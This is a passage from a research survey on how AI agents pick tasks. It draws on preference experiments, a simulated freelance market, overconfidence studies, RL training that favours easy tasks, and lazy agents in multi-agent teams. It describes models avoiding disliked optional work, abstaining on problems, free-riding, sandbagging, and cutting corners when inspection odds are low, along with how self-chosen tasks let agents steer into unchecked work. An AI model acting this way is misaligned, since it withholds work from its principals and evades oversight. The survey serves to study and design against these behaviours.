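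This kind of exit resembles dropping a task after claiming it. The results suggest that Opus 4 used the exit mainly to avoid harmful or abusive requests and didn't use it to avoid ordinary work. But the categories are based on what the user wanted, so they can't show whether the model would also leave a coding task that became long or frustrating.

How a user words a request also affects which tasks models pick. In the June tests, every model preferred slightly warm requests to both insulting and very flattering ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, unlike earlier models, shows no aversion to tasks requested in a cold or contemptuous tone.

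Eleos came closest to testing an optional task. In interviews, one version of Mythos Preview had named "corporate positivity-speak" as something it would write only reluctantly. Eleos confirmed that the model wrote such texts without protest when instructed. But when it learned that the user didn't care whether they got done, it declined many of them, which it didn't do with other mundane tasks. An unclaimed item on a shared list can look similarly optional, so tests in which a user assigns the work may miss this kind of avoidance. Whether a model does a disliked task worse when it has to do it is a separate question.

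### Changing the role or the beneficiary

A model's preferences also depend on the persona it is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, then repeated the choices with prompts that gave the model a persona. Preference scores under an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.146 with those of the ordinary assistant. That is close to zero, so the evil persona's ranking was largely unrelated to the assistant's rather than reversed.

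Smaller instructions also changed which tasks models picked. For example, telling a model that it adores cheese made it more likely to pick tasks about cheese. Gilg and colleagues could predict such shifts from the model's internal activity, using a formula they had fitted to the assistant's choices. They could also cause shifts in Gemma's choices by adding the pattern they had found with the formula to the internal activity for one task and subtracting it from the activity for the other. This moved the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

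A designer may therefore be able to make an agent take work it would otherwise leave by adding a sentence to the prompt. But a preference measured on the plain assistant may not hold once the same model has a role in a team. Gilg and colleagues used personas with striking characters, and a job title such as "tester" or "reviewer" may change a model's preferences much less.

Training can change whom a model chooses to benefit. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about why people use AI. The sets of documents covered the same 1,625 situations but gave the users different motives, such as helping others or exploiting them. They then used Wang and colleagues' method to offer the models tasks that would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody.

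On Kumar and colleagues' scale, the original model favored tasks for the user over tasks for a third party by 1.57. After training on documents about exploitative users, it had almost no preference (0.15). The pattern was less clear when they repeated the experiment with OLMo, another open model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

Who benefits from a task could matter on a shared codebase, where some work mainly helps other agents, such as the clean-up and documentation that Carlini assigned to particular agents. Kumar and colleagues didn't include other agents among the beneficiaries, so their experiment can't show whether agents would have neglected such work.

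### From two tasks to a shared list

A preference between two tasks can have a larger effect when agents choose from a long list. Suppose a list has twenty tasks, and nineteen are equally attractive while one scores 310 points lower, the penalty for an unwelcome answer. If the formula for choosing between two tasks also holds for many, the next agent has about a 0.9% chance of picking the unpopular task, compared with 5% if it were as attractive as the rest. The unpopular task would be the last one left 56% of the time. If new tasks keep arriving, as they did at Cursor, it could wait much longer.

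This calculation assumes that the presence of other agents changes nothing, and only one of these experiments comes close to testing that. In one version of its test, Anthropic told Mythos Preview that the tasks came from a shared queue and that other agents would complete whatever it left. The model's ranking stayed fairly similar, with correlations between rankings of 0.73 to 0.89 across this and most other wordings. But the other agents existed only in the prompt, so none of them could take the best task first, and Mythos Preview never saw a task it had passed over go unclaimed.

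A wording that asked for the most helpful task was the exception. Mythos Preview's ranking of tasks by helpfulness correlated at only 0.48 with its ranking by preference. In one example, it chose to develop an art experience about an animal's senses over a low-cost water filter, even though it acknowledged in its reasoning that the filter was more useful. This is probably the clearest evidence in these experiments of a model choosing by taste against its own judgment of what would help. However, Anthropic's standard prompt told the model that the choice was entirely up to it, and an agent instructed to serve a project's goals might choose differently.

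The models may also have realised that they were in an experiment. Wang and colleagues think this matters less here than in most tests, because the model has to do the task it picks and it isn't obvious which choice would look good. This argument is persuasive for Roman numerals but less so for harmful or obscene requests, where a model can easily guess what a tester hopes to see. Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, and the model doesn't always mention it in its reasoning. These experiments also didn't vary what a model believed about checking or scoring, so they can't detect strategic cherry-picking.

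Finally, none of the models earned anything. A gap of 310 points measures how reliably a model avoids a task when it loses nothing by doing so. It doesn't measure how much extra pay or credit would persuade the model to take the task, and a small bonus might be enough.

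## A simulated job market where language models bid for work

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) study how language models behave when they compete for pay. They built AI-Work, a simulated job market modelled on freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, where workers compete on price and reputation. The models earn only simulated dollars, but the researchers prompt each one to earn as much as it can.

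### How a round works

The main experiment put eight language models and two fixed-rule agents, included for comparison, in one market. Each job required one of four skills, and each skill had four jobs with budgets of about $10, $8, $6 and $4. Each job had a 0.8 probability of appearing in each round, so there were usually about 13 to choose from.

In each round, an agent either bids or trains. To bid, it lists up to five jobs in order of preference, with a price for each, and it can win at most three. It may ask for more than the client's budget. An agent that trains earns nothing, but it improves one of its skills, each of which is a number between 0 and 1. Every skill starts at 0.4, and each training session closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so the first session raises a skill to 0.46. An agent sees the current jobs and budgets, everyone's total earnings and the winners of the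 last ten rounds. It can't see its rivals' prices or anyone's true skill, including its own.

A fixed formula stands in for the clients and weighs price against reputation:

U = q^(1−w) × x^(−w)

Here U is the score of a bid, q is the agent's reputation for the skill (from 0 to 1), x is its price divided by the client's budget, and w is the weight on price, normally 0.4. Suppose agent A has a reputation of 0.5 and bids $8 for a $10 job, while agent B has a reputation of 0.7 and bids the full $10. A scores 0.5^0.6 × 0.8^(−0.4) ≈ 0.72 and B scores 0.7^0.6 ≈ 0.81. To beat B, A would have to bid about $6.

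The simulation offers each job to its highest-scoring bidder, with a small random element in the ranking. If an agent already holds three jobs and gets an offer for one it ranked higher, it gives up the job it ranked lowest. That job then goes to the next-best bidder.

In the main experiments, the models don't carry out the jobs. The simulation sets the quality of each result close to the agent's skill and then updates the agent's reputation. For each skill it keeps a total r of good evidence and a total s of bad evidence. After a result of quality y (also from 0 to 1), the new values are:

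r′ = λ × r + y

s′ = λ × s + (1 − y)

reputation = (r′ + W × a) / (r′ + s′ + W)

The factor λ is normally 0.5, so each new result halves the weight of every past one. The number a is the recent average result of all agents at that skill, and W is the weight of that average, normally 1.

For example, an agent with r = 1, s = 0.5 and a = 0.5 has a reputation of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60. If it then delivers a poor result of 0.4, r′ = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and s′ = 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85, so its reputation falls to 1.4 / 2.75 ≈ 0.51. To score as well as before, it would have to cut its price by about 22%. A result of 0.9 would have raised its reputation to 0.69.

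### Eight models over 100 rounds

Chiu and colleagues ran this market ten times. Of the two fixed rules, "Greedy" bids 80% of the budget on the best-paid jobs, and "Specialist" bids 90% on jobs in an order that never changes.

| Agent | Earnings | Bid attempts that won work | Winning price / budget | Rounds spent training | Average budget of first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $727 | 92.6% | 0.55 | 2.9% | $8.20 |
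| GPT-5 | $703 | 58.9% | 0.74 | 1.9% | $8.40 |
| GLM-4.5 | $649 | 55.8% | 0.78 | 5.6% | $8.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | $587 | 47.1% | 0.87 | 10.9% | $8.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $494 | 52.6% | 0.73 | 13.0% | $8.30 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | $458 | 44.6% | 0.79 | 6.0% | $7.00 |
| Kimi K2 | $443 | 50.4% | 0.76 | 12.0% | $8.10 |
| Specialist rule | $375 | 33.7% | 0.91 | 20.8% | $9.50 |
| Greedy rule | $284 | 21.9% | 0.80 | 11.1% | $10.00 |
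| Llama 4 Maverick | $212 | 18.6% | 0.86 | 0.0% | $9.50 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, asked for little more than half the budget and won work in 92.6% of its attempts. (An attempt probably means a round of bidding, since an agent that lists five jobs can win only three.) GPT-5 earned nearly as much while asking much higher prices. Their 95% confidence intervals are ±$227 and ±$333, so another ten runs could easily reverse their order.

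Of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash trained the most and had the best average reputation, but it came fifth. The rules may explain why training didn't help more. An agent that bids and wins nothing gets a free training session in the skill its first-choice job required. It improves as much as an agent that chose to train, so it loses nothing by trying for a job first.

Llama 4 Maverick went after the best-paid jobs, never trained and earned the least. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to its failure to keep a consistent strategy over many rounds. But the Greedy rule also did badly, and both had to compete with most of their rivals for the best-paid jobs. On a shared task list with a flat rate, the first agent to claim an attractive task keeps the full reward. Bidding forces agents to undercut each other for that reward, which lowers it and makes less popular jobs relatively more attractive.

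### Unfilled jobs and missing difficulty

Some jobs probably went unfilled. Chiu and colleagues report vacancies only for a separate test with agents that acted at random, but their other figures allow a rough estimate for the language models. Clients offered 12.8 jobs a round at an average of $7, or about $8,960 over 100 rounds. Dividing each agent's earnings by its average winning price gives the total budget of the jobs it won, and these totals add up to about $6,600. Roughly a quarter of the work by value would therefore have been left undone, even though the ten agents could together have taken 30 jobs a round. The estimate combines averages from ten runs, so the true figure could be quite different.

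Seven of the eight models tended to rank jobs with above-average budgets first, but the models still bid for lower-paying jobs. Across all their bids, the average budget was between $6.50 and $7.10 for every model except Llama, which is close to the average on offer. Jobs may have stayed open because agents failed to coordinate and too many bid for the same ones in a given round, rather than because they avoided the $4 jobs.

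A bigger limitation is that jobs in AI-Work don't differ in difficulty. The quality of a result depends only on the agent's skill and a little chance, so an agent is as likely to do a $10 job well as a $4 job that needs the same skill. Doing a job costs the agent nothing, and nobody checks some jobs more closely than others. An agent therefore has no hard, risky or monitored work to avoid. Ranking jobs by pay isn't cherry-picking in itself, because a larger budget may mean that the client values the job more.

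If some jobs were harder than others, the rules would give agents a reason to avoid the harder ones, because a poor result would lower an agent's reputation by the same amount on a hard job as on an easy one. Human markets with public ratings have the same problem. An agent could ask for a higher price to make up for the risk, but that would lower its score.

One experiment tested whether pay can redirect agents. It used four agents and two skills, with jobs worth about $10 for one skill and about $1 for the other, and swapped the pay levels at round 30. Agents prompted to think strategically moved 12.5 percentage points of their bids to the newly valuable skill, while agents with a standard prompt moved 3.6 points. These shifts are small for a tenfold change in pay, but an agent could bid for five jobs a round and fewer than five were typically open. Agents could therefore bid for nearly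 everything, which left little room for the share of bids going to each skill to change. A tighter limit on bids would have made the test more informative.

### Visible prices and pay for quality

Chiu and colleagues also changed the rules of the market. In one comparison, showing agents the winning prices from the previous round lowered winning bids in the last ten rounds from 0.71 of the budget to 0.61. These figures are averages over ten versions of the market with different rules for scoring, reputation, training or matching, and winning bids fell in every version.

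In a real market, agents' costs would limit how low prices could go. An agent in AI-Work spends nothing on a job, so winning it at any price above zero is better than losing it. If hard jobs took more computation than easy ones, undercutting could make the hard jobs unprofitable while the easy ones stayed profitable, unless agents charged more for the hard jobs.

The other comparison was between flat fees and quality-based pay. Under the normal flat fee, an agent receives its full price however badly it does the job. Under quality-based pay, it receives its price multiplied by the quality of the result, so an agent that bids $6 and produces work with a quality of 0.5 receives $3. Switching to quality-based pay raised average client utility, the experimenters' measure of how well clients do, from 0.31 to 0.66, with increases in all ten versions of the market.

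Agents trained a little more under quality-based pay (23.7% of rounds instead of 19.3%), but in the last ten rounds training increased in only four of the ten versions. Part of the gain may therefore come from clients paying less for poor work rather than from better work. Quality-based pay could also make cherry-picking worse if jobs differed in difficulty, since agents would earn less from the same bid on a hard job.

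### Prompting for strategy

Chiu and colleagues wrote a prompt that tells a model to assess its own abilities, work out what its rivals are doing and plan ahead before it acts. They tested it in 25 markets of 16 agents, using GPT-5 for all the language-model agents. Agents with the new prompt took 14.3% of earnings on average, compared with 9.7% and 9.3% for agents with two standard prompts.

Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the effect. In a separate experiment, agents with the strategic prompt had a 6.1% market share, while those with similarly long prompts on less relevant themes, such as clear communication, averaged 2.8%. The experimenters also tested the prompt's three parts separately and in combination. Self-assessment had the largest effect, raising average market share from 10.2% to 14.8%. Modelling rivals and planning each added about three percentage points.

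Agents with the strategic prompt were told to look for niches with less competition, and some did. In its reasoning, one agent singled out two jobs because no strong rival had been winning that kind of work. In the 25 markets, the first choices of agents with the strategic prompt had an average budget of $7.70, compared with $8.10 and $8.80 for agents with the standard prompts. This is consistent with avoiding crowded jobs, but the difference nearly disappeared in later comparisons. When agents do avoid crowded jobs, their strategic thinking helps the principal, because they profit by taking work that others have left.

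### Accepting jobs they can't do

Success in AI-Work depended partly on agents knowing how good they were. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) directly tests whether models know this, using real programming tasks on which failure costs money.

The experimenters offered a model nine contracts in a row, each to write a short Python function. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Correct code earned $1, wrong code cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted before the next offer. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them on average, and ran 512 sequences per model. A model that accepted or declined every contract would break even on average. A model that knew exactly what it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered.

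Every model was overconfident, and its average predicted chance of success stayed above 50% even after it had seen itself fail. GPT-4.1 went on accepting about as many contracts as before and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline contracts, and by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its profits rose even though it got no better at telling the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. It could already rank tasks by difficulty to some extent, but the ranking was of no use until it became more selective.

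The main problem was the models' inaccurate estimates of their chances of success, rather than how they acted on them. Barkan and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' choices and found that each model fairly consistently accepted work above some level of confidence and declined it below that level. Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 80% when it is really 40%. Accepting is sensible given that estimate, because the expected gain is 0.8 − 0.2 = 60 cents, but the model loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 20 cents on average.

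An agent overclaims when it takes a task it is likely to fail, which is the opposite error to cherry-picking. On a shared list, the task looks as if someone is dealing with it, and a better agent can't claim it in the meantime. In an auction that compares stated confidence, the most overconfident bidder may win.

However, overclaiming sometimes leads an agent to attempt valuable work. The hard task from the first section pays 5 on success, costs the agent 4 and succeeds half the time. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.95 expects a profit of 0.95 × 5 − 4 = 0.75, so it takes the task once the easy ones have run out. The agent loses 1.5 on average, but the principal, who values success at 20, benefits on average.

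Overconfidence may also hide risk aversion. All the models were risk-averse, meaning they required better than even odds to accept an even bet. Suppose a model accepts a contract only when it estimates its chance of success at above 70%. If it overestimates every chance by 20 points, it accepts any contract with a true chance above 50%, which is the right cutoff. If developers correct its estimates but not its caution, it will start to decline contracts with a 60% chance of success, each worth 20 cents on average. Better calibration could thus cause an agent that accepts too many contracts to accept too few. Barkan and colleagues found that a modest fall in confidence led to a large fall in the number of contracts that models accepted.

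Models may not detect that they are failing once they have started, either. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software problems and asked for a new prediction after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. An agent that becomes more overconfident as it works will probably keep working on a task it should hand back.

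The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and current models may judge their own abilities better. The experimenters had to switch off hidden reasoning in the contract experiment, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before stating its confidence. That restriction didn't apply to the software problems, where the reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others.

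### How self-knowledge affects task choice

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on ten tasks and 40% of the time on ten others. If it predicts the same success rate for all twenty, it chooses among them without regard to its ability and succeeds 65% of the time on average. If it can distinguish the two groups, it chooses the first ten and succeeds 90% of the time.

Who does the other ten tasks, if anyone, depends on the rest of the team. If a second agent has the opposite strengths and knows them, the two specialise and succeed 90% of the time on every task. If the second agent is a copy of the first, both want the same ten tasks and, under a flat rate, leave the other ten until last. Those tasks may go undone even if a 40% chance of success would justify an attempt. In both cases, the agents know their own strengths equally well and follow the same rule.

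Self-knowledge would also help an agent that wanted to conceal its abilities. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model aiming for a particular low score has to know which questions it can answer. For example, a model might be able to answer 60 of 100 questions, believe it can answer 90, and want to score 50. If it tries only 50 of those 90 and deliberately fails the rest, it will get about 33 right, and a score that far below its ability may reveal the deception. Current overconfidence offers some protection against sandbagging, but developers have good reasons to reduce it. A market like AI-Work would add to those reasons, because self-assessment raised earnings there more than any other part of the prompt.

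### Live markets for AI agents

Chiu and colleagues describe several job sites for AI agents that appeared in early 2026, including ClawGig, ClawTasks and WORQ. Some advertise open jobs, others offer bounties, and some let agents delegate work to other agents. New agents can join cheaply, and the sites do little to verify their abilities, so a client may have even less information about them than in the simulation.

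The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a larger venture on 30 June 2026. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) describes its two parts. In the Agent Marketplace, developers list agents with their services and prices. In the Task Marketplace, agents post work for other agents and pay only when they receive the results. OKX's marketing chief said the company is aiming at crypto developers and people who run a business alone, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

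Avoidance would be easier to see among posted tasks, because a task that nobody takes is visible, while a service that no developer offers never appears in the catalogue. Paying on delivery puts the cost of a failed attempt on the worker, much as the $1 penalty did in the contract experiment. This gives a cautious agent a reason to avoid difficult jobs, while an overconfident one can waste a lot of computation on them.

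According to *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, early demand was for small jobs that agents could repeat cheaply, such as checking the risk of a transaction or supplying market data. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* names the security firm CertiK and the data provider CoinAnk among the first participants. The early demand for small jobs could mean that agents prefer easy, standard work, but it could just as well reflect what customers wanted or what the launch partners already sold. Some developers are building tools to help agents choose jobs. One project on HackQuest, a site for programming competitions, searches the marketplace for open jobs that fit an agent's skills, which could help the agent specialise or pick out the easy ones.

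Neither the launch coverage nor Chiu and colleagues' survey of agent job sites gives figures on which tasks go unclaimed. Future markets could make these figures easier to collect. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, a standard for jobs between agents, the client's money stays in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work, and is refunded if the job expires first. A market that used the standard could count expired jobs by type and price. It would also need to record whether an agent had ever agreed to do each job, because a job can expire after a failed attempt or without any attempt.

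## How reward and monitoring can teach agents to avoid work

Nobody trained the models in AI-Work on their earnings, so a model that earned less by pursuing the best-paid jobs would probably pursue them again in the next run. Rewards during training, however, have a lasting effect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model also chooses its tasks, training changes which ones it chooses.

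### Learning to pick the easy task

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it did in those with a negative one. Many versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of the numbers below but not their signs.

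In the first section's example, the agent succeeds 95% of the time on the easy task and 50% of the time on the hard one. If a manager assigns the tasks, each has its own prompt and therefore its own group. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the average on the easy task is 0.95, so a success has an advantage of 0.05 and a failure −0.95. On the hard task, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. The advantages in each group average zero, so the model isn't penalized for being assigned the hard task, and a success on it has ten times the advantage of a success on the easy one.

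Now put both tasks on a board and let the prompt be "pick one and do it". The model makes eight attempts, four on each task. If the results match the odds, the group's average is (0.95 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.725, and the average advantages are:

- picking the easy task: 0.95 − 0.725 = +0.225
- picking the hard task: 0.5 − 0.725 = −0.225

A successful attempt at the hard task still has an advantage of 0.275, so training reinforces the steps that led to it. But half of the attempts fail, and each failure has an advantage of −0.725. The model can therefore get better at the hard task while becoming less inclined to pick it.

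This pressure continues as the model's choices shift. If the model picks the easy task with probability s, picking it has an average advantage of 0.45 × (1 − s), and picking the hard one has −0.45 × s. When the model picks the hard task only 5% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight contain no attempt at it (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). Those groups provide no training signal about the hard task. Even if training on other work has made the model capable of the hard task, it may rarely attempt it and get rewarded for succeeding.

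As with flat pay, this does harm when the hard task is worth more and the score doesn't reflect that. A success on the hard task would have to score 1.9 for the two choices to have the same expected score, since 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95. A trainer could compare each attempt only with other attempts at the same task, which removes the pressure to pick easy tasks altogether. But then the model also can't learn to specialise in the tasks it is relatively good at.

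No published experiment seems to train a language model to pick from a list of tasks and track how its picks change. But many prompts that look like a single task also let the agent choose among several. An agent told to improve a codebase can fix a typo or redesign the storage layer, and group-relative training would compare the two attempts directly. Lin suspects that coding agents learned in training to leave core code alone, which would fit this mechanism, though their caution could have other sources.

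### Penalties for failure

Penalizing failure strengthens the pressure to choose the easy task over the hard one. If a failure scores −F instead of 0, that pressure grows in proportion to 1 + F.

| Penalty for failure | Average score, easy task | Average score, hard task | Advantage of picking easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.225 / −0.225 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | +0.45 / −0.45 |
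| 3 | 0.80 | −1.00 | +0.90 / −0.90 |

If the model can also do nothing and score 0, an attempt has a positive expected score only when its chance of success is above F / (1 + F), where F is the penalty for failure. That cutoff is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. For a penalty of 19 it is 95%, so even the easy task is no better than doing nothing.

Training can discourage risky work even when it isn't difficult. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at both editing a test file and migrating a customer database. A success at either scores 1, a failed edit scores 0, and a failed migration scores −5. The edit then averages 0.9 and the migration 0.4. The edit is 0.25 above the mean of the two and the migration 0.25 below it, so training favors the edit and discourages the migration. That is reasonable if a failed migration does five times as much damage as a success does good,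 and if a successful migration is worth no more than a successful edit. But a designer may pick a large penalty just to make the model careful, and so teach it to leave the migration to somebody else.

Training has produced something like this in a real model. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language-model team on programming problems, with a solver that writes code and an auditor that checks it. In experiments that trained only the solver, it came to abstain on almost every problem. Training both models together, with rewards that changed during training, avoided this collapse and cut coding hallucinations by 52% compared with the best baselines.

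In their simplified example, an abstention is worth 0.1, a correct answer 1 and an undetected error −1. A solver rewarded with these values and not audited should attempt a problem only if its chance of success, p, satisfies 2p − 1 > 0.1, or p > 0.55. A model early in training may fall below that cutoff on most problems, so abstaining can earn it more reward. Abstaining from an assigned problem is different from picking an easier one, but both can result from comparing the average scores of the options.

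### Lazy agents in jointly trained teams

The best-documented case of training that teaches agents to leave work to others comes from teams with a shared reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes this "lazy agent" problem in pairs of simple agents trained to cooperate in mazes. When one network controlled both agents, one could end up active and the other idle. Once one agent had learned something useful, the other's experiments got in its way and lowered the team's reward, so training discouraged the second agent from experimenting.

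They illustrate the problem with two footballers whose team earns a reward for each goal. One becomes the better scorer, so the other's shots do worse than average and that player learns to avoid shooting. Suppose the two take equal numbers of shots, and the better player scores from 30% of them and the weaker from 10%. The average is 20%, so a shot by the weaker player has an advantage of −0.1, as if shooting were the hard task on a board. Passing to the better scorer is sensible specialisation, but the weaker player also stops practising and may hesitate in front of an open goal.

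Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was to estimate each agent's contribution separately. Each agent's part of the network estimates the future reward from that agent's own observations and actions, and training adjusts the parts so that their sum matches the team's reward:

Q_team ≈ Q_1 + Q_2

The agents still learn only from the team's reward, but each one no longer gets full credit or blame for what its partner did. In the paper's two-player tasks, this worked much better than a single controller or two agents that learned independently from the team's reward.

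Eight years later, the problem appeared in language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns working on mathematics problems. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both are the same model with different prompts. Training rewards only the final answer and gives every turn the same credit.

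After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated what the planner had written. To measure each agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to one agent's step and checked how much its prediction of the next step changed. If the prediction hardly changed, the step had contributed little. Both agents contributed substantially before training. During ReMA's training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner came to do nearly everything. A prompt that discouraged trivial responses narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

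Zhang and colleagues trace much of this to ReMA's training formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns to keep long conversations from dominating. Suppose two attempts reach the right answer with the same advantage, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn of the short attempt gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the long one 1/6, so training reinforces the short attempt's opening moves three times as strongly. Blank replies and summaries tend to occur in short conversations, and early in training, attempts with a lazy agent did take fewer turns.

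The formula's bias towards short conversations is clear only among attempts that beat the average. A weight of 1/2 makes a penalty larger, just as it does a reward, so a short failure should lose more per turn than a long one. This contradicts their claim that when short and long attempts both fail, the formula favors the short ones by penalizing them less.

Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem, so Zhang and colleagues made two more changes. They rewarded steps for their influence on what followed, averaging over similar steps in different attempts so the measure depended less on wording. They also let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart, and rewarded a restart when dropping that work made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. They call the result Dr. MAMR. The table gives average scores, in percent, on seven sets of mathematics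 problems.

| System | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, prompting only | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Two agents, ReMA training | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| One agent, GRPO training | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR training | 58.43 | 62.49 |

ReMA's two-agent system did worse on average than a single trained agent. Dr. MAMR beat the single agent by more than three points with the smaller model and four with the larger. On a set of olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.34 with the full method, 45.31 without the influence reward, and 47.85 with the old division by turns. Both changes seem to matter, but rewarding influence is risky because a misleading step can also have a large influence.

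Idling in a team differs from choosing tasks because the reasoning agent has no list to pick from. It contributes nothing on its turn and its partner does the work, so no task stays open. This is moral hazard, and it shows up as wasted capacity or wrong answers. When an agent passes over a hard task on a list, anyone who reads the list can see that the task is still open. A shared reward also affects the two problems differently, because it gives each agent an incentive to get every task done but also to leave the work to a colleague.

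Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, compare this free riding to a student group project with a single grade, where "rational laziness" can benefit a student. Suppose that attempting a task earns a team an average reward of 10, and that the effort subtracts 4 from the reward of the agent that does it. In a team of two, each agent's share is 5, so the agent that attempts the task still gains. In a team of four, each share is only 2.5, so each agent prefers to wait for another to do it. ReMA's agents had no such penalty for effort, but dividing by the number of turns acted like a hidden penalty on long conversations.

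### Effort moves to what is measured

Even a single agent with no colleagues can neglect part of its job. The standard account is by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer sees only a noisy measure of each. With two tasks, the wage is

w = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

where b is a fixed payment, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results, and a₁ and a₂ are the bonuses for each unit of result. The worker adds effort to a task until one more unit would cost as much as the bonus it brings. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, as when both use the same hours, raising the bonus for one draws effort away from the other.

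Suppose an agent will do ten units of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it divides them. It can write features, which automated tests measure, or make the code easy to maintain, which isn't measured. The principal needs both, so the value of the project is the product of the two efforts. If the agent is told to split its effort evenly, it does, and the project is worth 5 × 5 = 25. If even a tiny bonus for passing tests is added, the agent puts all ten units into features, which doubles its measured results but reduces the project's value to 10 × 0 = 0.

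Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus when an important part of the job is hard to measure. Their best-known example is teachers' pay, where a bonus for test scores may draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. They also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that the employer can pay strong bonuses in the first job without reducing effort in the second. Carlini similarly used separate agents for documentation and design criticism.

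The model assumes a worker who responds to pay and prefers to avoid effort. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that this is a useful way to model AI agents, partly because agents may absorb their providers' interest in saving computation. As preliminary evidence, they point to a drop in Claude Code's performance on complex engineering work. The tool's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the drop to letting the AI model decide how long to think and to a medium default effort level. The case shows how a company's settings can reduce effort that users can't see, but not that an AI model learned to save effort for its own reward.

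The multitask model predicts that agents choosing from a shared task list will crowd towards closely measured work, because they can earn credit there. They may still avoid monitored tasks when the monitoring, such as an inspection, can only penalize them.

### When cutting corners pays

Suppose an agent saves 2 by cutting corners, such as by skipping tests it was supposed to write, and loses 10 if an inspector catches it. If inspectors check a task with probability q and always notice cut corners when they check, cutting corners gains the agent 2 − 10q on average, which is positive only when q is below 0.2. In Agarwal and colleagues' model of a solver and an auditor, the break-even audit rate is likewise the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by its loss when an audit catches it. This rule follows a tradition in law and economics that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime.

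If inspectors notice only half of all shortcuts, the cutoff rises to 0.4. A larger penalty lowers the cutoff, and a penalty of 20 would reduce the original cutoff to 0.1. But heavy penalties also discourage honest agents from difficult or risky work if inspectors can't tell a shortcut from an honest failure.

The inspector's incentives matter as well. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, an auditor earns a reward for each catch, pays a cost for each audit and loses something for flagging good work. When nearly all the work is good, auditing doesn't pay, so the auditor stops and the solver starts to misbehave again. The two balance only when the share of good work is

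(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

In the simplest version of Agarwal and colleagues' setup, the auditor is penalized for a false alarm whenever it audits good work. Suppose it gains 5 for catching bad work, loses 1 for each audit, and loses another 1 for each false alarm. The incentives then balance when 4/6, or about 67%, of the work is good. The size of the solver's penalty doesn't affect this share. Doubling the penalty halves the auditing needed to deter the solver, but the auditor then audits less. Since the balance is also unstable, Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards during training.

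How a principal distributes inspections matters more when agents choose their own tasks. Suppose half of a team's agents cut corners whenever they expect to gain from it, and the other half never do. Inspectors check each task in one half of the workload with probability 0.5 and never check the other half. If the principal assigns tasks at random, the corner-cutters get half of the uninspected tasks, so they cut corners on a quarter of all the work. If the agents choose for themselves, the corner-cutters can take every uninspected task and cut corners on half of all the work. The inspectors find no shortcuts in either case, because agents don't expect to gain from cutting corners on tasks that might be inspected.

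The principal could prevent this without any extra inspections. If inspectors spread the same number of checks evenly, each task has a 0.25 probability of being checked. That is above the cutoff of 0.2, so an agent has no reason to cut corners on any task or to choose tasks by how likely they are to be checked. But an even spread means that dangerous work isn't checked more often than other work. Where that matters, the principal could check dangerous work more often and still keep the probability above the cutoff on every task.

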